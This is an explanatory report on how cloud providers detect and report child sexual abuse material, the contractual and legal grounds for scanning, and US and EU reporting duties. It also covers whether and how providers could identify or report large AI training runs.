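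Google says it now considers the surrounding content and other context before deciding on a penalty, which can range from a warning to the loss of the account. A user can appeal twice. If a business uses the same login for its cloud projects, a mistake about one folder could cut off those projects as well as its photo storage.

### Which cloud products do the companies scan?

Whether Amazon, Microsoft and Google scan for CSAM depends on which cloud product the customer uses.

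| | Consumer storage | Hosted AI services | Rented machines and storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Hash matching of images uploaded to Amazon Photos, with human review | Automatic checks of images going into and out of models | Acts on outside reports; describes no routine matching |
| Microsoft | Hash matching of images and videos in OneDrive | Automated review of prompts and answers for abuse | Describes no routine matching |
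| Google | Hash matching in Google Accounts; classifiers on suspicious Drive accounts | Image checks on requests to Claude; output filters on Gemini | Accepts outside reports; describes no routine matching |

Hash matching is most firmly established in consumer services, but even there coverage has gaps. In *Tech giants are still making minimal efforts to tackle the growing scourge*, the regulator eSafety complained that Apple, Discord, Google and Microsoft didn't use hash matching on all parts of their services.

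Amazon and Google now also scan for CSAM in their hosted AI services. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, if Bedrock detects apparent CSAM in an image that a customer submits or a model produces, it may block the request, and Amazon may store the image, review it and report it to NCMEC. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a narrower check, which examines images in requests to Anthropic's models but not the models' responses. For its own Gemini models, Google Cloud blocks CSAM in the output with a filter that customers can't adjust.

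Microsoft describes more general monitoring of the models it sells through Azure, its cloud platform. Software looks for signs of abuse in prompts and answers, and authorized employees may read what it flags. Approved customers can have human review switched off. Microsoft doesn't mention hash matching in this description, but its *Addressing AI and Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse Risks* says the company uses PhotoDNA on uploads to two consumer products, Copilot and Bing Image Creator.

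The providers monitor some AI customers much more closely than others. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from the usual logging of suspicious prompts. But for the most capable models from outside developers, such as Claude Fable and GPT Astra, Google logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days, unless the developer has approved an exception. Amazon does the same for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Large business customers therefore accept some monitoring of content because a model is powerful, but only when they send prompts to a finished model on the provider's own system, not for the code and data of a model they are training.

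The companies describe a different approach for rented machines and storage. Amazon removes CSAM from the websites it hosts when it learns of it, often from hotlines such as NCMEC. In 2025, hotlines sent Amazon 676 notifications about 208 accounts across its businesses. When the account belonged to a customer of Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division, the customer resolved the problem without further intervention 91% of the time. This makes sense if, for example, the customer is a photo-sharing site and one of its users uploaded the image, because the site can delete a single picture, while AWS might have to cut off the whole site.

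AWS also encourages those customers to scan for themselves. It sells Thorn's Safer through its marketplace, and an AWS guide refers customers to the hash lists of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. In that arrangement, the customer chooses to scan its users' uploads and AWS supplies the computers.

Google has a form for outsiders to report abuse on the machines and storage it rents out. Microsoft's disclosures to eSafety cover services such as OneDrive, Outlook, Teams and Xbox, but not Azure infrastructure. The three companies may still match hashes on rented storage, but they publicize their CSAM work at such length that they would presumably mention it if they did so routinely. The popular claim is right about most consumer storage and increasingly right about hosted AI, but there is little evidence that it holds for the rented infrastructure on which a developer would train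 a frontier model.

### What encryption prevents

Hash matching needs a readable picture. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device scrambles the picture and only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The company in between could compute a hash of the scrambled data, but that hash would match nothing on the list. Matching also fails if a customer encrypts files on its own computers before uploading them to rented storage.

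Ordinary storage encryption doesn't prevent hash matching, because a photo service that holds the keys can decrypt a picture to display it and compute its hash at the same time. Who holds the keys also matters for hosted AI. Google doesn't encrypt its abuse-monitoring logs with customer-controlled keys, so customers can't use such keys to stop Google's reviewers from reading the logs.

A company can move the check onto the user's device, where the picture is still readable. Apple does something like this in its end-to-end encrypted messaging service. Software on the phone detects nudity and blurs the picture, but it doesn't identify CSAM or report anything to Apple. The user decides whether to report it. eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 3* accepts that encryption makes detection harder and suggests using behavioral signals and giving users better ways to report abuse.

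Encryption explains only some of the gaps. Microsoft Teams isn't end-to-end encrypted by default, so Microsoft could read the material, but eSafety found that the company used no tools to detect new abuse images on Teams.

### Who files the reports

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, all but about 170,000 of them from companies. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report, but only a little over 300 did so that year, and five of them accounted for more than three quarters of the total. The Senate Judiciary Committee published NCMEC's counts for eight companies that Grassley was investigating:

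| Company | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly 11 million |
| TikTok | More than 3.6 million |
| Amazon AI Services | More than 1.1 million, nearly all later retracted |
| Snapchat | More than 752,000 |
| Discord | Nearly 490,000 |
| X.AI | More than 135,000 |
| Grindr | More than 111,000 |
| Roblox | More than 65,000 |

These eight companies made 81% of all reports, and most of them run social networks, messaging services or games. A high count can mean a company searches thoroughly or that it reports carelessly. NCMEC complained, for instance, that TikTok routinely reported content unrelated to child exploitation.

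Google wasn't part of the inquiry. As of late 2025, its transparency report listed 599,046 reports covering 2.8 million pieces of content, and 360,375 penalized accounts. In *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM*, a Google announcement from August, Brooks (2026) counts about 53,000 reports in the previous 30 days. Automated detection found 99.57% of the content Google reported in the second half of 2025, but Brooks doesn't separate hash matching from classifiers, or Google Cloud from YouTube and consumer accounts.

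Business storage seems to produce far fewer reports. Box, which sells file storage mainly to companies, made 1,131 in 2025. Amazon's figures allow a rough estimate for its cloud division, AWS. Excluding reports about the training data, Amazon filed 22,124 that year, and Amazon Photos reported 21,437 images. If each image led to one report, fewer than 700 reports remain for all the other businesses in Amazon's count, including AWS. Most of those probably began with outside tips, because Amazon confirmed and reported 595 items that hotlines had flagged.

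## On what legal grounds do providers scan?

Amazon seems to depend on outside tips about the infrastructure it rents out, and its contract with cloud customers helps explain why. A provider owns the machines it rents out, and in the United States it can generally examine what is on them unless a privacy statute or one of its own promises prevents it. In the European Union, it also needs a legal basis for handling personal data (information about identifiable people).

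Providers rely on four grounds: customer consent, enforcement of their own rules, protection of their service and, for a few kinds of material, a law that specifically permits the search. Some mainly let a provider look at data, and others let it act against a customer. None automatically lets it report its findings to a government.

### Consent through the contract

A customer accepts the AWS Customer Agreement, Amazon's standard cloud contract, by clicking "I Accept" or by using the service. In it, AWS (2026) promises not to access or use a customer's content "except as necessary to maintain or provide the Services" or to comply with the law or a binding government order. In another clause, the customer consents to letting Amazon use the content to provide the services. This consent clearly covers storing a file, copying it to a second disk and sending it back on request.

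How much further it goes depends on what "maintain" means. Amazon could plausibly argue that it has to remove a malicious file that threatens other customers' machines. It would have a weaker argument for searching everyone's storage for material that is illegal but does the service no harm.

According to Lu, Microsoft denies its staff access by default, builds no backdoors into its products, gives no government its encryption keys, and answers only valid legal demands such as subpoenas and court orders. Google's terms are the loosest of the three because they let it "monitor" its services, but they also require it to maintain its security measures, including encryption, which limits what it could monitor in practice.

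Amazon's promise covers content but leaves out much of what a provider knows about its customers. In its Service Terms, AWS (2026) excludes from content the names, tags and access rules that customers attach to their machines, and advises them to put nothing confidential there. If a developer tags a cluster "frontier pretraining", the promise doesn't protect that tag. Amazon may also use information about how customers use its services to improve those services, though it promises not to use an individual account's usage data to compete with that customer.

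Neither clause mentions looking for abuse. An older AWS agreement had a clause that let the company process "Service Attributes" (its name for usage data and similar account information) to investigate fraud, abuse or violations. The data privacy section of the current agreement has no such clause.

Accepting these terms is a much weaker form of consent than buying a scanning product. A business that pays for Google's memory scanner has asked for the scanning, benefits from it and can switch it off, whereas a customer must accept the general terms to rent anything at all. Amazon can also change its terms by posting a new version on its website, and it treats continued use as agreement. These changes take effect immediately, so a new scanning clause could come with less warning than a price increase, for which Amazon promises 30 days' notice.

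The contract also binds only the customer. If a photo-sharing site runs on Amazon's machines, Amazon makes the site responsible for telling its users how it handles their data and for getting any consent the law requires. The section on US constitutional challenge covers whether accepting a provider's terms gives up constitutional rights against the government.

### Enforcing the acceptable use policy

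An acceptable use policy lists what customers may not do. The current one from AWS (2021) fits on a single page and has six bans:

- illegal or fraudulent activity
- violating the rights of others
- threatening or encouraging violence, terrorism or other serious harm
- content or activity that promotes child sexual exploitation
- breaking into or disrupting computers and networks
- spam

Amazon put its ban on cryptocurrency mining in its Service Terms. According to Lu, Google's policy has similar prohibitions, including one on using its services for any "unlawful or invasive purpose".

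Under its policy, Amazon "may investigate any suspected violation" and remove or disable whatever breaks the rules. This wording applies when Amazon already suspects a violation. It doesn't clearly entitle Amazon to search every customer for signs of one, and it doesn't mention reading content. If the policy and the Customer Agreement conflict, the agreement prevails, so the agreement's promise not to access content should still apply during an investigation.

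Amazon also has the less intrusive option of asking customers about their content. The Service Terms require customers to provide any information about their content that Amazon reasonably requests to check their compliance. If Amazon reasonably believes that content breaks the law or the contract, it normally notifies the customer, who has two business days to remove it before Amazon may act. Amazon can act without notice if the content is illegal or threatens its services.

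Amazon has much more freedom to stop serving a customer than to inspect one. It may suspend an account as soon as it gives notice, if it reasonably determines that the customer's use is a security risk, could be fraudulent or could expose anyone to liability. It may also end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice.

### How Microsoft enforced its terms against an Israeli military unit

On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that a unit of the Israel Defense Forces was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone call recordings it had allegedly obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm. The company also said that its standard terms of service prohibit this kind of use.

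In September, Microsoft's president, Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain subscriptions held by Israel's Ministry of Defense, including specific cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft left its other work for the ministry in place, and Smith said the decision did not affect its cybersecurity work for Israel.

Smith said the reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, including "financial statements, internal documents, and email and messaging communications", and did not access the ministry's content. Smith presented this as a general rule, writing that "we do not access our customers' content in this type of investigation". The records supported parts of The Guardian's report, including information about how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and about its use of AI services.

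A provider can therefore enforce a rule about the purpose of a customer's work without reading their files. But storage figures can't show whether a file contains an intercepted phone call or a payroll, and Smith conceded that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Internal emails may have helped provide some of the missing information, because employees who support a large account often know what the customer uses it for.

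Microsoft was also investigating a published allegation about one customer. It presumably already had the storage and billing records, but nothing in Smith's account suggests that it had noticed a problem in them before the newspaper published the allegation. The case is good precedent for checking a tip against usage records, but weaker precedent for scanning all customers' records.

Usage records would be stronger evidence of a large training run than they were of surveillance, because the number of chips and hours is much of what an overseer would want to know. But a large training run doesn't break any rule comparable to the term Microsoft could cite, which forbade mass surveillance of civilians.

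### Protecting the service

Scanning for malware and mining fits most easily under the third ground, because both can harm the provider or its other customers. Lu finds that the leading providers monitor how customers use computing resources for performance, resource management and security. Providers can justify this monitoring without a special law because all three purposes are part of running a cloud.

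In the United States, two federal statutes make exceptions for communications providers. The Wiretap Act generally bans intercepting communications, but lets a provider do so where this is a necessary part of running the service or protecting its own "rights or property". The Stored Communications Act restricts access to stored messages, but exempts access that the service's provider authorizes. It also lets a provider disclose content when necessary to protect its rights or property.

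Congress wrote these rules with telephone and email companies in mind, and it isn't clear how they apply to companies that rent out computing infrastructure. The exemption for stored messages covers providers of an "electronic communication service", which lets people send and receive messages. A company that rents out processors may instead provide a "remote computing service", which offers storage and processing to the public and isn't named in the exemption. It is also unclear when data passing between two chips in a training cluster counts as a communication. If the statutes don't apply, the provider doesn't need an exemption to scan, and its contract with the customer may be the main limit.

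The Stored Communications Act also treats disclosing customer data separately from examining it. It generally bars the providers it covers from voluntarily giving customer records to a government agency, even records that don't include the content of communications, unless an exception applies, such as the customer's consent. A provider might therefore be allowed to calculate the size of a customer's training run from billing records but not to send the figure to the federal government on its own initiative.

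### The EU's temporary permission to scan messages

EU law has a clearer example of the fourth ground, specific legal permission. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 prohibits monitoring communications without users' consent, with some exceptions. For years it didn't cover web-based email or messaging apps, and some of their providers searched for CSAM under general data protection law. On December 21, 2020, a change in the EU's definition of communications services brought these services under the directive, and their providers' voluntary scanning lost its legal basis.

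Regulation 2021/1232 temporarily exempted providers from two of the directive's confidentiality rules so that they could look for child sexual abuse, report it and remove the material. The exemption permitted scanning but did not require it. It applied to "number-independent interpersonal communications services", meaning services such as messaging, web-based email and internet calls that don't depend on telephone numbers.

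The EU meant the exemption to last until it passed a permanent law, which the European Commission had proposed in May 2022. Negotiations were slow, and lawmakers extended the exemption once, to April 3, 2026. In March 2026, Parliament rejected a second extension by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*. The regulation therefore expired, and providers had no EU-wide exemption for almost four months.

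Parliament voted on the revived exemption again in July, at its second reading. More members voted to reject it (314) than to keep it (276), but rejection at that stage required an absolute majority of all members, which was 360 votes. These figures come from EDRi's *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026), an account by a digital rights network that campaigned against the scanning. Members did add protection for end-to-end encrypted messages. National governments completed the adoption on July 23, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026).

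The replacement is Regulation 2026/1881, according to Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026), a page on a Norwegian site that tracks EU legislation. It took effect on July 31, 2026 and runs until April 3, 2028. In the final text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), the permission comes with detailed conditions:

- **Purpose.** The provider may process messages for the "sole purpose" of detecting, reporting and removing child sexual abuse material and detecting and reporting attempts to groom children.
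- **Technology.** The provider must use the least intrusive technology available and assess its effect on privacy beforehand. Software that scans text may look for suspicious patterns, but must not be able to work out what a message is about.
- **Exclusions.** The exemption doesn't cover end-to-end encrypted messages or the scanning of audio.
- **Human review.** A person must confirm suspected new material or grooming before the provider reports it. The regulation doesn't demand this for matches with known images.
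- **Openness.** Providers must tell users about the scanning and publish annual reports that include their error rates. The first reports are due by the end of January 2027.
- **Storage.** Providers may keep data about a suspected case for at most 12 months.

The regulation only lifts the confidentiality rules that would otherwise prevent scanning, so a provider that meets all these conditions still needs a separate legal basis for processing personal data.

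The exemption doesn't cover file storage or rented machines. Their providers don't need it, because a photo backup or a cluster of AI chips isn't a service for exchanging messages between people. They must justify scanning under the contract and general data protection law.

Lawmakers also wrote in the regulation's preamble that intrusions on the confidentiality of messages "cannot be justified merely on the grounds that providers were using certain technologies" before the directive covered them. This is a caution against arguing from precedent, since scanning needed a law with its own safeguards even though providers were already doing it.

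A sixth round of political negotiations on the permanent law ended on September 29 without agreement on scanning private chats, according to Rudl, in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026), a report for the German news site netzpolitik.org. According to EDRi, the negotiators had already agreed to protect encryption. They still had to decide whether detection should be mandatory or voluntary, and whether it should cover everyone's messages or only those of particular suspects.

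### What the EU forbids governments to demand

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online intermediaries, treats cloud computing as a form of hosting. Article 8 forbids any general obligation on providers to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. A court or authority can still order a provider to deal with a specific item or case.

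A host generally isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about. Searching for such material could put that protection at risk, because the provider may appear to have taken responsibility for what its customers store. Under Article 7, a provider doesn't lose its protection merely because it investigates illegal content voluntarily, in good faith and with care. It still has to act on any illegal content it finds.

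This protection doesn't give providers a right to access data. A provider that searches voluntarily must still comply with message confidentiality rules, data protection law and its own contract. The act also requires providers to describe in their terms any tools they use to moderate customers' content, including automated ones, so a provider could not lawfully leave such a program out of its contract.

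Data protection law restricts how providers may use or share the results. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organization must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not reuse it for incompatible ones. A provider that keeps billing records of which engineer started which machines can't assume it may pass them to an AI regulator. The rule covers only personal data, so it doesn't apply to a figure such as a company's total chip-hours if that figure identifies no one.

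### Which grounds would cover a search for training runs?

Suppose a company rents tens of thousands of AI chips from Amazon for three months, pays every bill and doesn't mention that it is training a frontier model. Amazon could estimate the number of operations from its billing records. Its promise not to access customer content wouldn't prevent this, because the records belong to Amazon and don't contain the customer's code or data. But the clauses on usage information don't expressly provide for using the records to look for frontier training.

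Amazon's acceptable use policy gives it little reason to investigate a customer for running a large computing job. None of the policy's six bans concerns the size of a job, so even a correct estimate of 10²⁶ operations wouldn't indicate a violation. Microsoft and Google also ban harmful uses, and a customer could break those rules by building a model for cyberattacks, but the number of operations wouldn't show that it had.

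Amazon's terms offer two indirect grounds for acting against frontier training runs. The first is the ban on illegal activity. If a government made it unlawful to train a large model without declaring it, an undeclared run would break Amazon's existing policy. The second is a clause in the Service Terms that requires customers to give accurate and complete information, including when they ask for higher usage limits. Amazon could ask anyone requesting thousands of chips what they were for, and a customer that answered falsely would be in breach whatever it was training.

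Protecting the service is a weak legal ground for detecting training, because a developer that uses the chips it has paid for isn't threatening anyone's machines. Providers collect power and network readings to keep clusters working properly, so using those readings to look for undeclared training would be a new purpose.

The specific permissions don't cover searches for training runs either. The EU's exemption for messages applies only to fighting child sexual abuse, and Article 7 of the Digital Services Act protects searches for illegal content, which a lawful training run is not. It is less certain whether Article 8 would prevent an EU country from ordering providers to look for such runs. Its ban refers to information that customers transmit or store, and to signs of illegal activity. A duty to report totals from billing records might therefore be allowed, but a duty to search customers'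 files for model weights would be much harder to defend.

Amazon would ordinarily break its promise if it read a customer's code or training data without consent. The promise has exceptions for legal requirements, so Amazon could read this material if a valid statute or binding order required it to, but it would have to notify the customer unless the law prohibited notice. An informal request from officials wouldn't be enough for Amazon to hand over content, although the same agreement allows Amazon to terminate a customer's account to comply with "requests of governmental entities".

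The most direct solution would be a new contract term requiring customers to declare training runs above a certain size and allowing the provider to check those declarations against its usage records. Google already ties prompt logging to the capability of the model a customer is using, so a rule based on capability would not be entirely new. Amazon could add such a term for its ordinary customers by posting it online. But a company renting enough chips to train a frontier model has probably negotiated its own contract, and it may be a valuable enough customer to refuse the term.

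## What must providers report, and must they look for it?

Contracts and legal exemptions determine what a provider may look for, but very little of that searching is compulsory. US law requires providers to report CSAM they know about, and EU law requires them to report some threats to life, but neither reporting duty includes a duty to search. The EU's security rules come closest to one, by requiring cloud providers to monitor their own systems for attacks.

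### What the US law on CSAM requires

The main US statute, 18 U.S.C. 2258A, applies to any "provider", which Congress defined in the *CyberTipline Modernization Act of 2018* as an electronic communication service provider or a remote computing service. Cloud infrastructure fits the second category, which the U.S. Code defines as storage or processing offered to the public, so the reporting duty should cover Amazon's rented machines as well as its photo storage. A company that builds one cluster for one AI developer might fall outside the definition, since it may not be offering anything to the public.

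A provider must report "as soon as reasonably possible" once it has "actual knowledge" of facts that point to an apparent crime, according to the statute's text in PolicyRisk's *Reporting Requirements of Providers*. It isn't in breach merely because a more careful company would have noticed those facts. It may, but need not, report signs that someone is planning a CSAM crime. The statute leaves open whether a hash match that no employee has looked at counts as actual knowledge, but companies that report every match automatically don't need to resolve that question.

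A provider must report the facts and its own contact details to NCMEC's CyberTipline. Everything else is at its "sole discretion", including the suspect's identity and IP address, the time of the upload and even the image. NCMEC must make the report available to at least one law enforcement agency. Since December 2025, it must also pass on any supplemental data in the report.

After reporting, the provider must preserve the material for a year, store it securely and limit which employees can see it. The provider faces a fine only if it "knowingly and willfully" fails to report.

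### What the REPORT Act changed

The preservation period and the fines come from the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act*, or REPORT Act, which became law on May 7, 2024.

| | Before the act | Since the act |
|---|---|---|
| What providers must report | Apparent CSAM crimes | Also child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children |
| How long they must preserve the material | 90 days | One year |
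| Maximum fine for a first failure | $150,000 | $850,000 with at least 100 million monthly users, otherwise $600,000 |
| Maximum fine for a later failure | $300,000 | $1 million with at least 100 million monthly users, otherwise $850,000 |

The longer preservation period addressed a common complaint. Police often returned to a company after the 90 days and found that it had deleted the evidence, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, a summary of research based on 66 interviews. The act also protects the vendors that NCMEC hires to handle this material from most lawsuits, which should make it easier for NCMEC to use outside storage.

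The wider duty seems to have increased reporting. NCMEC says that from 2024 to 2025, reports of online enticement rose 158% and reports of child sex trafficking rose 323%, and it credits the act with part of both increases. Some of the growth may reflect more crime, but the totals don't show how much.

### A duty to report without a duty to search

Under subsection (f), the statute does not require a provider to monitor its customers or the content of their communications, or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for evidence of these crimes. Before 2018, the last of these exemptions used only the verb "seek." Hash matching was already common when Congress substituted the more specific verbs, so Congress evidently knew that it was choosing not to require this kind of scanning.

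Heim and colleagues are therefore wrong, at least about US federal law, to write that cloud providers have a legal obligation "to detect and report" CSAM. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's narrower wording is more accurate. Britain goes further. Codes under its Online Safety Act recommend hash matching for certain high-risk services, including some file-sharing services, although companies may meet their safety duties in other ways.

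In the US, the duty to report depends on what a provider knows, so a provider that scans its customers' files may find abuse it must report and risks fines, while one that never scans has little to report. Providers of rented infrastructure seem to learn of abuse mostly from outside, through hotlines. If the customer holds the encryption keys, the provider may never learn of it, and the statute doesn't require the provider to change its systems to make detection possible.

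If a law on AI training copied this wording, providers could easily comply by doing nothing. Amazon has billing records for every customer, but it might have no "actual knowledge" that one of them had passed 10²⁶ operations until someone calculated the total. To get reliable reports, legislators would also have to require providers to do that calculation. Section 2258A offers no precedent for this duty to look, which would apply to usage records rather than content.

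### One match, from upload to arrest

When someone uploads a known abuse image to a consumer photo service that uses hash matching, people make decisions at most of the stages that follow, but the company can automate almost all of its own part.

1. **The match.** NCMEC's analysts have already judged the image, perhaps years earlier, and added its hash to their list. The service's software finds the match by itself.
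2. **The company's review.** An employee may open the file to confirm the match. Some companies skip this step because they lack reviewers or want to spare them the sight.
3. **The report.** The company decides which details to send, either case by case or once, when its engineers set up automatic reporting. The form has boxes to indicate that someone at the company viewed the file, or that the picture may be a meme.
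4. **NCMEC's triage.** NCMEC tries to work out where the uploader is and whether a child is in immediate danger. It escalated more than 53,000 urgent reports in 2025. If the company hasn't indicated that anyone there viewed the file, NCMEC's staff can't open it either.
5. **The police decision.** An officer decides whether the report deserves an investigation. If nobody at the company opened the file, the officer may need a judge to approve a warrant just to look at it.
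6. **The investigation.** An IP address identifies an internet connection, so investigators usually need a subpoena to get the subscriber's name, and a warrant to search the account or a home. A prosecutor then decides whether to bring charges.

The restrictions on opening files come from appeals court rulings on the Fourth Amendment, which the section on US constitutional challenge covers. Automatic reporting is cheaper for companies and spares their employees from viewing abuse, but under these rulings it can leave the police with a file they can't immediately open.

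### How many reports can the police use?

NCMEC labels a report a "referral" if it has enough information for the police to consider investigating, and "informational" if it has too little or concerns a picture that people have shared widely as a joke or in outrage. Some police agencies have chosen not to receive informational reports.

NCMEC's *Briefly*, a policy statement on reporting by online platforms, puts the share of reports classed as informational at about 37% in 2021, 51% in 2022 and 50% in 2023. The share fell to 22% in 2024, mostly because Meta began bundling reports about the same viral material. NCMEC estimates that the share would have been 46% without bundling. For 2025, NCMEC counts more than 18.8 million referrals and more than 4.5 million informational reports. These add up to more than the 21.3 million reports it received, so they can't be used to calculate a comparable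 percentage.

These shares are only a rough guide to usefulness. A report about a viral image can get the informational label even if it is complete and accurate. A narrower measure is the share of reports in which NCMEC can't tell where the offense took place, and therefore which police force should have the case. That share was about 4% from 2021 to 2023, more than 8% of industry reports in 2024 and more than 10% in 2025.

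The trend looks worse than it is, partly because bundling shrank the total number of reports in 2024, which raised the percentage even if the number of deficient reports hardly changed. In 2025, Amazon's 1.1 million reports about its AI training data probably made up about half of the reports without a location, and Amazon later retracted nearly all of them. But NCMEC also names 11 other companies, including Box and Zoom, for which more than half of the reports lacked this information.

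A complete report can also give an officer little indication of how urgent it is. The Stanford Internet Observatory describes two reports that each document one person uploading one image. Investigating one finds nothing further, while investigating the other reveals that the uploader is abusing a child. Nothing in either report would have shown the officer which to investigate first.

### Does the legal duty make reports worse?

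The statute plausibly encourages providers to report borderline content, because it penalizes failing to report much more clearly than reporting carelessly. In The Star's *Report urges fixes to online child exploitation CyberTipline* (2024), Stanford researcher Shelby Grossman says the system "incentivises platforms to be very conservative" and report borderline content, since a company could face a fine if it knew about CSAM and didn't report it. But a company risks no fine under section 2258A for leaving the uploader's IP address out of its report.

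Still, nobody has compared these reports with what companies would send if reporting were voluntary. The Stanford researchers also found more ordinary causes. Executives don't want engineers to spend time filling in the form properly, and experienced staff leave without writing down what they know. NCMEC hesitates to put its advice in writing, because if it told companies what to look for, courts might treat their searches as the government's. Newcomers therefore have to learn from other companies.

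Pressure can improve reports without a change in the law. After Senator Grassley wrote to eight companies in April 2026, NCMEC told him that all of them had worked with it to "significantly improve" their reporting, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. This is NCMEC's judgment, and the committee has an interest in publicizing it, but the praise is more credible because NCMEC had bluntly criticized the same companies a few months earlier.

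NCMEC also wants Congress to give companies incentives to include details about the user and the victim. Some companies object to the cost, since fuller reports might need human or legal review. Privacy advocates argue that the police should have to request these details case by case, with a subpoena or court order. Any duty to report AI training would raise the same dispute over what a report must contain, although a few figures from a customer's bill would be much easier to standardize than evidence of a crime.

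### Cyber incidents

Cloud providers must also report cyberattacks and outages, but the broadest US requirement isn't in force yet. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) needs a detailed rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which missed its October 2025 deadline to issue one. The final rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

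The EU's equivalent is the NIS2 Directive, its main cybersecurity law, which covers cloud computing providers. EU countries had until October 2024 to write it into national law, and many were late.

| | CIRCIA (United States) | NIS2 (European Union) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A qualifying cyber incident | A "significant" incident |
| First deadline | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes that the incident occurred | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
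| Later deadlines | 24 hours after any ransom payment | Fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that |
| Who receives it | CISA | A national authority or incident response team |

The European Commission has defined which incidents at cloud providers count as "significant". Examples include a complete service outage of more than 30 minutes and a suspected attack that compromises the confidentiality of data connected with the service.

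Some US providers will have further duties because they sell to the government. Forthcoming rules will require federal contractors that handle certain sensitive information to report breaches within 72 hours, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026).

The Commission's rules also require cloud providers to monitor and log activity on their own networks to detect incidents. Providers therefore have a duty to look, but its purpose is to protect the service and the people who depend on it. An incident is something that goes wrong with a system, such as a break-in, a leak or an outage, so a paying customer that breaks the provider's rules from its own account hasn't caused one.

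### Mining and malware

That distinction explains why incident law rarely applies to cryptocurrency mining. None of the incident or CSAM laws described here makes a customer's mining reportable in itself. If the customer is mining for itself, its machines are working as intended, and the provider has a breach of contract to deal with. If a hijacker is mining, the hijacker has usually broken into the customer's account rather than the provider's systems. Any duty to report the break-in would then normally fall on the customer, and only if the customer is in a covered industry and the damage is serious enough.

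*CISA Opens Notice and Comment Process on CIRCIA Draft Regulations*, the law firm Cooley's summary of the 2024 proposal, lists unauthorized access to a company's systems through a compromised cloud provider as one trigger for reporting. The affected customer would have to report that break-in, and the provider might have to report the one on its own systems.

Malware follows the same pattern. Finding a malicious file on a customer's disk doesn't by itself count as a significant incident at the provider. A separate US law from 2015 allows companies to share technical details of threats with the government and one another, but they don't have to. Infrastructure associations were urging Congress in November to renew the program for another 10 years, according to *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026).

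US federal law also doesn't generally require a business to report a customer's crimes. The "misprision of felony" statute punishes people who conceal a serious crime, but courts require an active step to hide it, so silence alone doesn't violate the statute.

### Threats to life in the European Union

The EU imposes a broader duty that covers more than one kind of crime. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act applies when a hosting provider becomes aware of information that makes it suspect a past, ongoing or likely crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety. The provider must "promptly" inform the police or judicial authorities of the EU country concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If it can't tell which country that is, it must inform the authorities where it is based, or Europol, the EU's police agency, or both.

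The act treats cloud computing as hosting, so Article 18 applies to rented infrastructure as well as social networks. Its threshold is lower than section 2258A's in one respect, because suspicion is enough. It also requires more information in the report, whereas a US provider can choose which details to include.

But the EU duty also depends on what the provider already knows. Article 8's ban on general monitoring duties still applies, and the preamble states that the act provides no legal basis for profiling users to identify possible crimes. Article 18 could apply if a provider learned, perhaps from a support request or a tip, that a customer was training a model to help with a planned attack. The size of the customer's computing job would not give the provider reason to suspect this.

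## What have governments asked cloud providers to report about AI training?

No US rule in force requires a cloud provider to tell the government that a customer is training a frontier model. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed one that would have covered only foreign customers. A year later President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, and Commerce seems never to have finished the rule. The US government has since relied on export controls, which require companies to know who is using their chips. The European Union, California and New York have put their reporting duties on AI developers instead.

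### Two executive orders

The US effort began with an order against hacking that had nothing to do with AI. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to make US cloud infrastructure providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. Hackers abroad were renting American machines, attacking from them and moving to new ones before investigators could trace the attacks. The order also allowed Commerce to restrict accounts linked to countries or people with a record of such abuse.

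President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, extended the effort to AI training. Companies developing the most powerful models had to report on their training and safety tests, and owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power. A cloud provider that owned such a cluster could meet this requirement without disclosing anything about its customers. A separate provision directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring providers to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

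Until Commerce chose its own technical criteria, the order required that such a model be trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and on a cluster in a single data center capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster that fast would need about 100,000 H100s, based on the chip's peak 16-bit speed. Fewer than 40,000 could perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A foreign customer could therefore have used a smaller cluster for longer, passing the operations threshold without meeting the definition.

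### The proposed rule of January 2024

BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two orders in one proposal. It would have required US companies that rent out infrastructure, including resellers, to report. BIS estimated that there were between 25 and 1,837 such companies. The higher figure assumes that every telecommunications reseller in the country also resells cloud computing. Foreign subsidiaries of US providers would have been exempt. A foreign reseller would have reported to its US supplier, which would have passed the report to Commerce.

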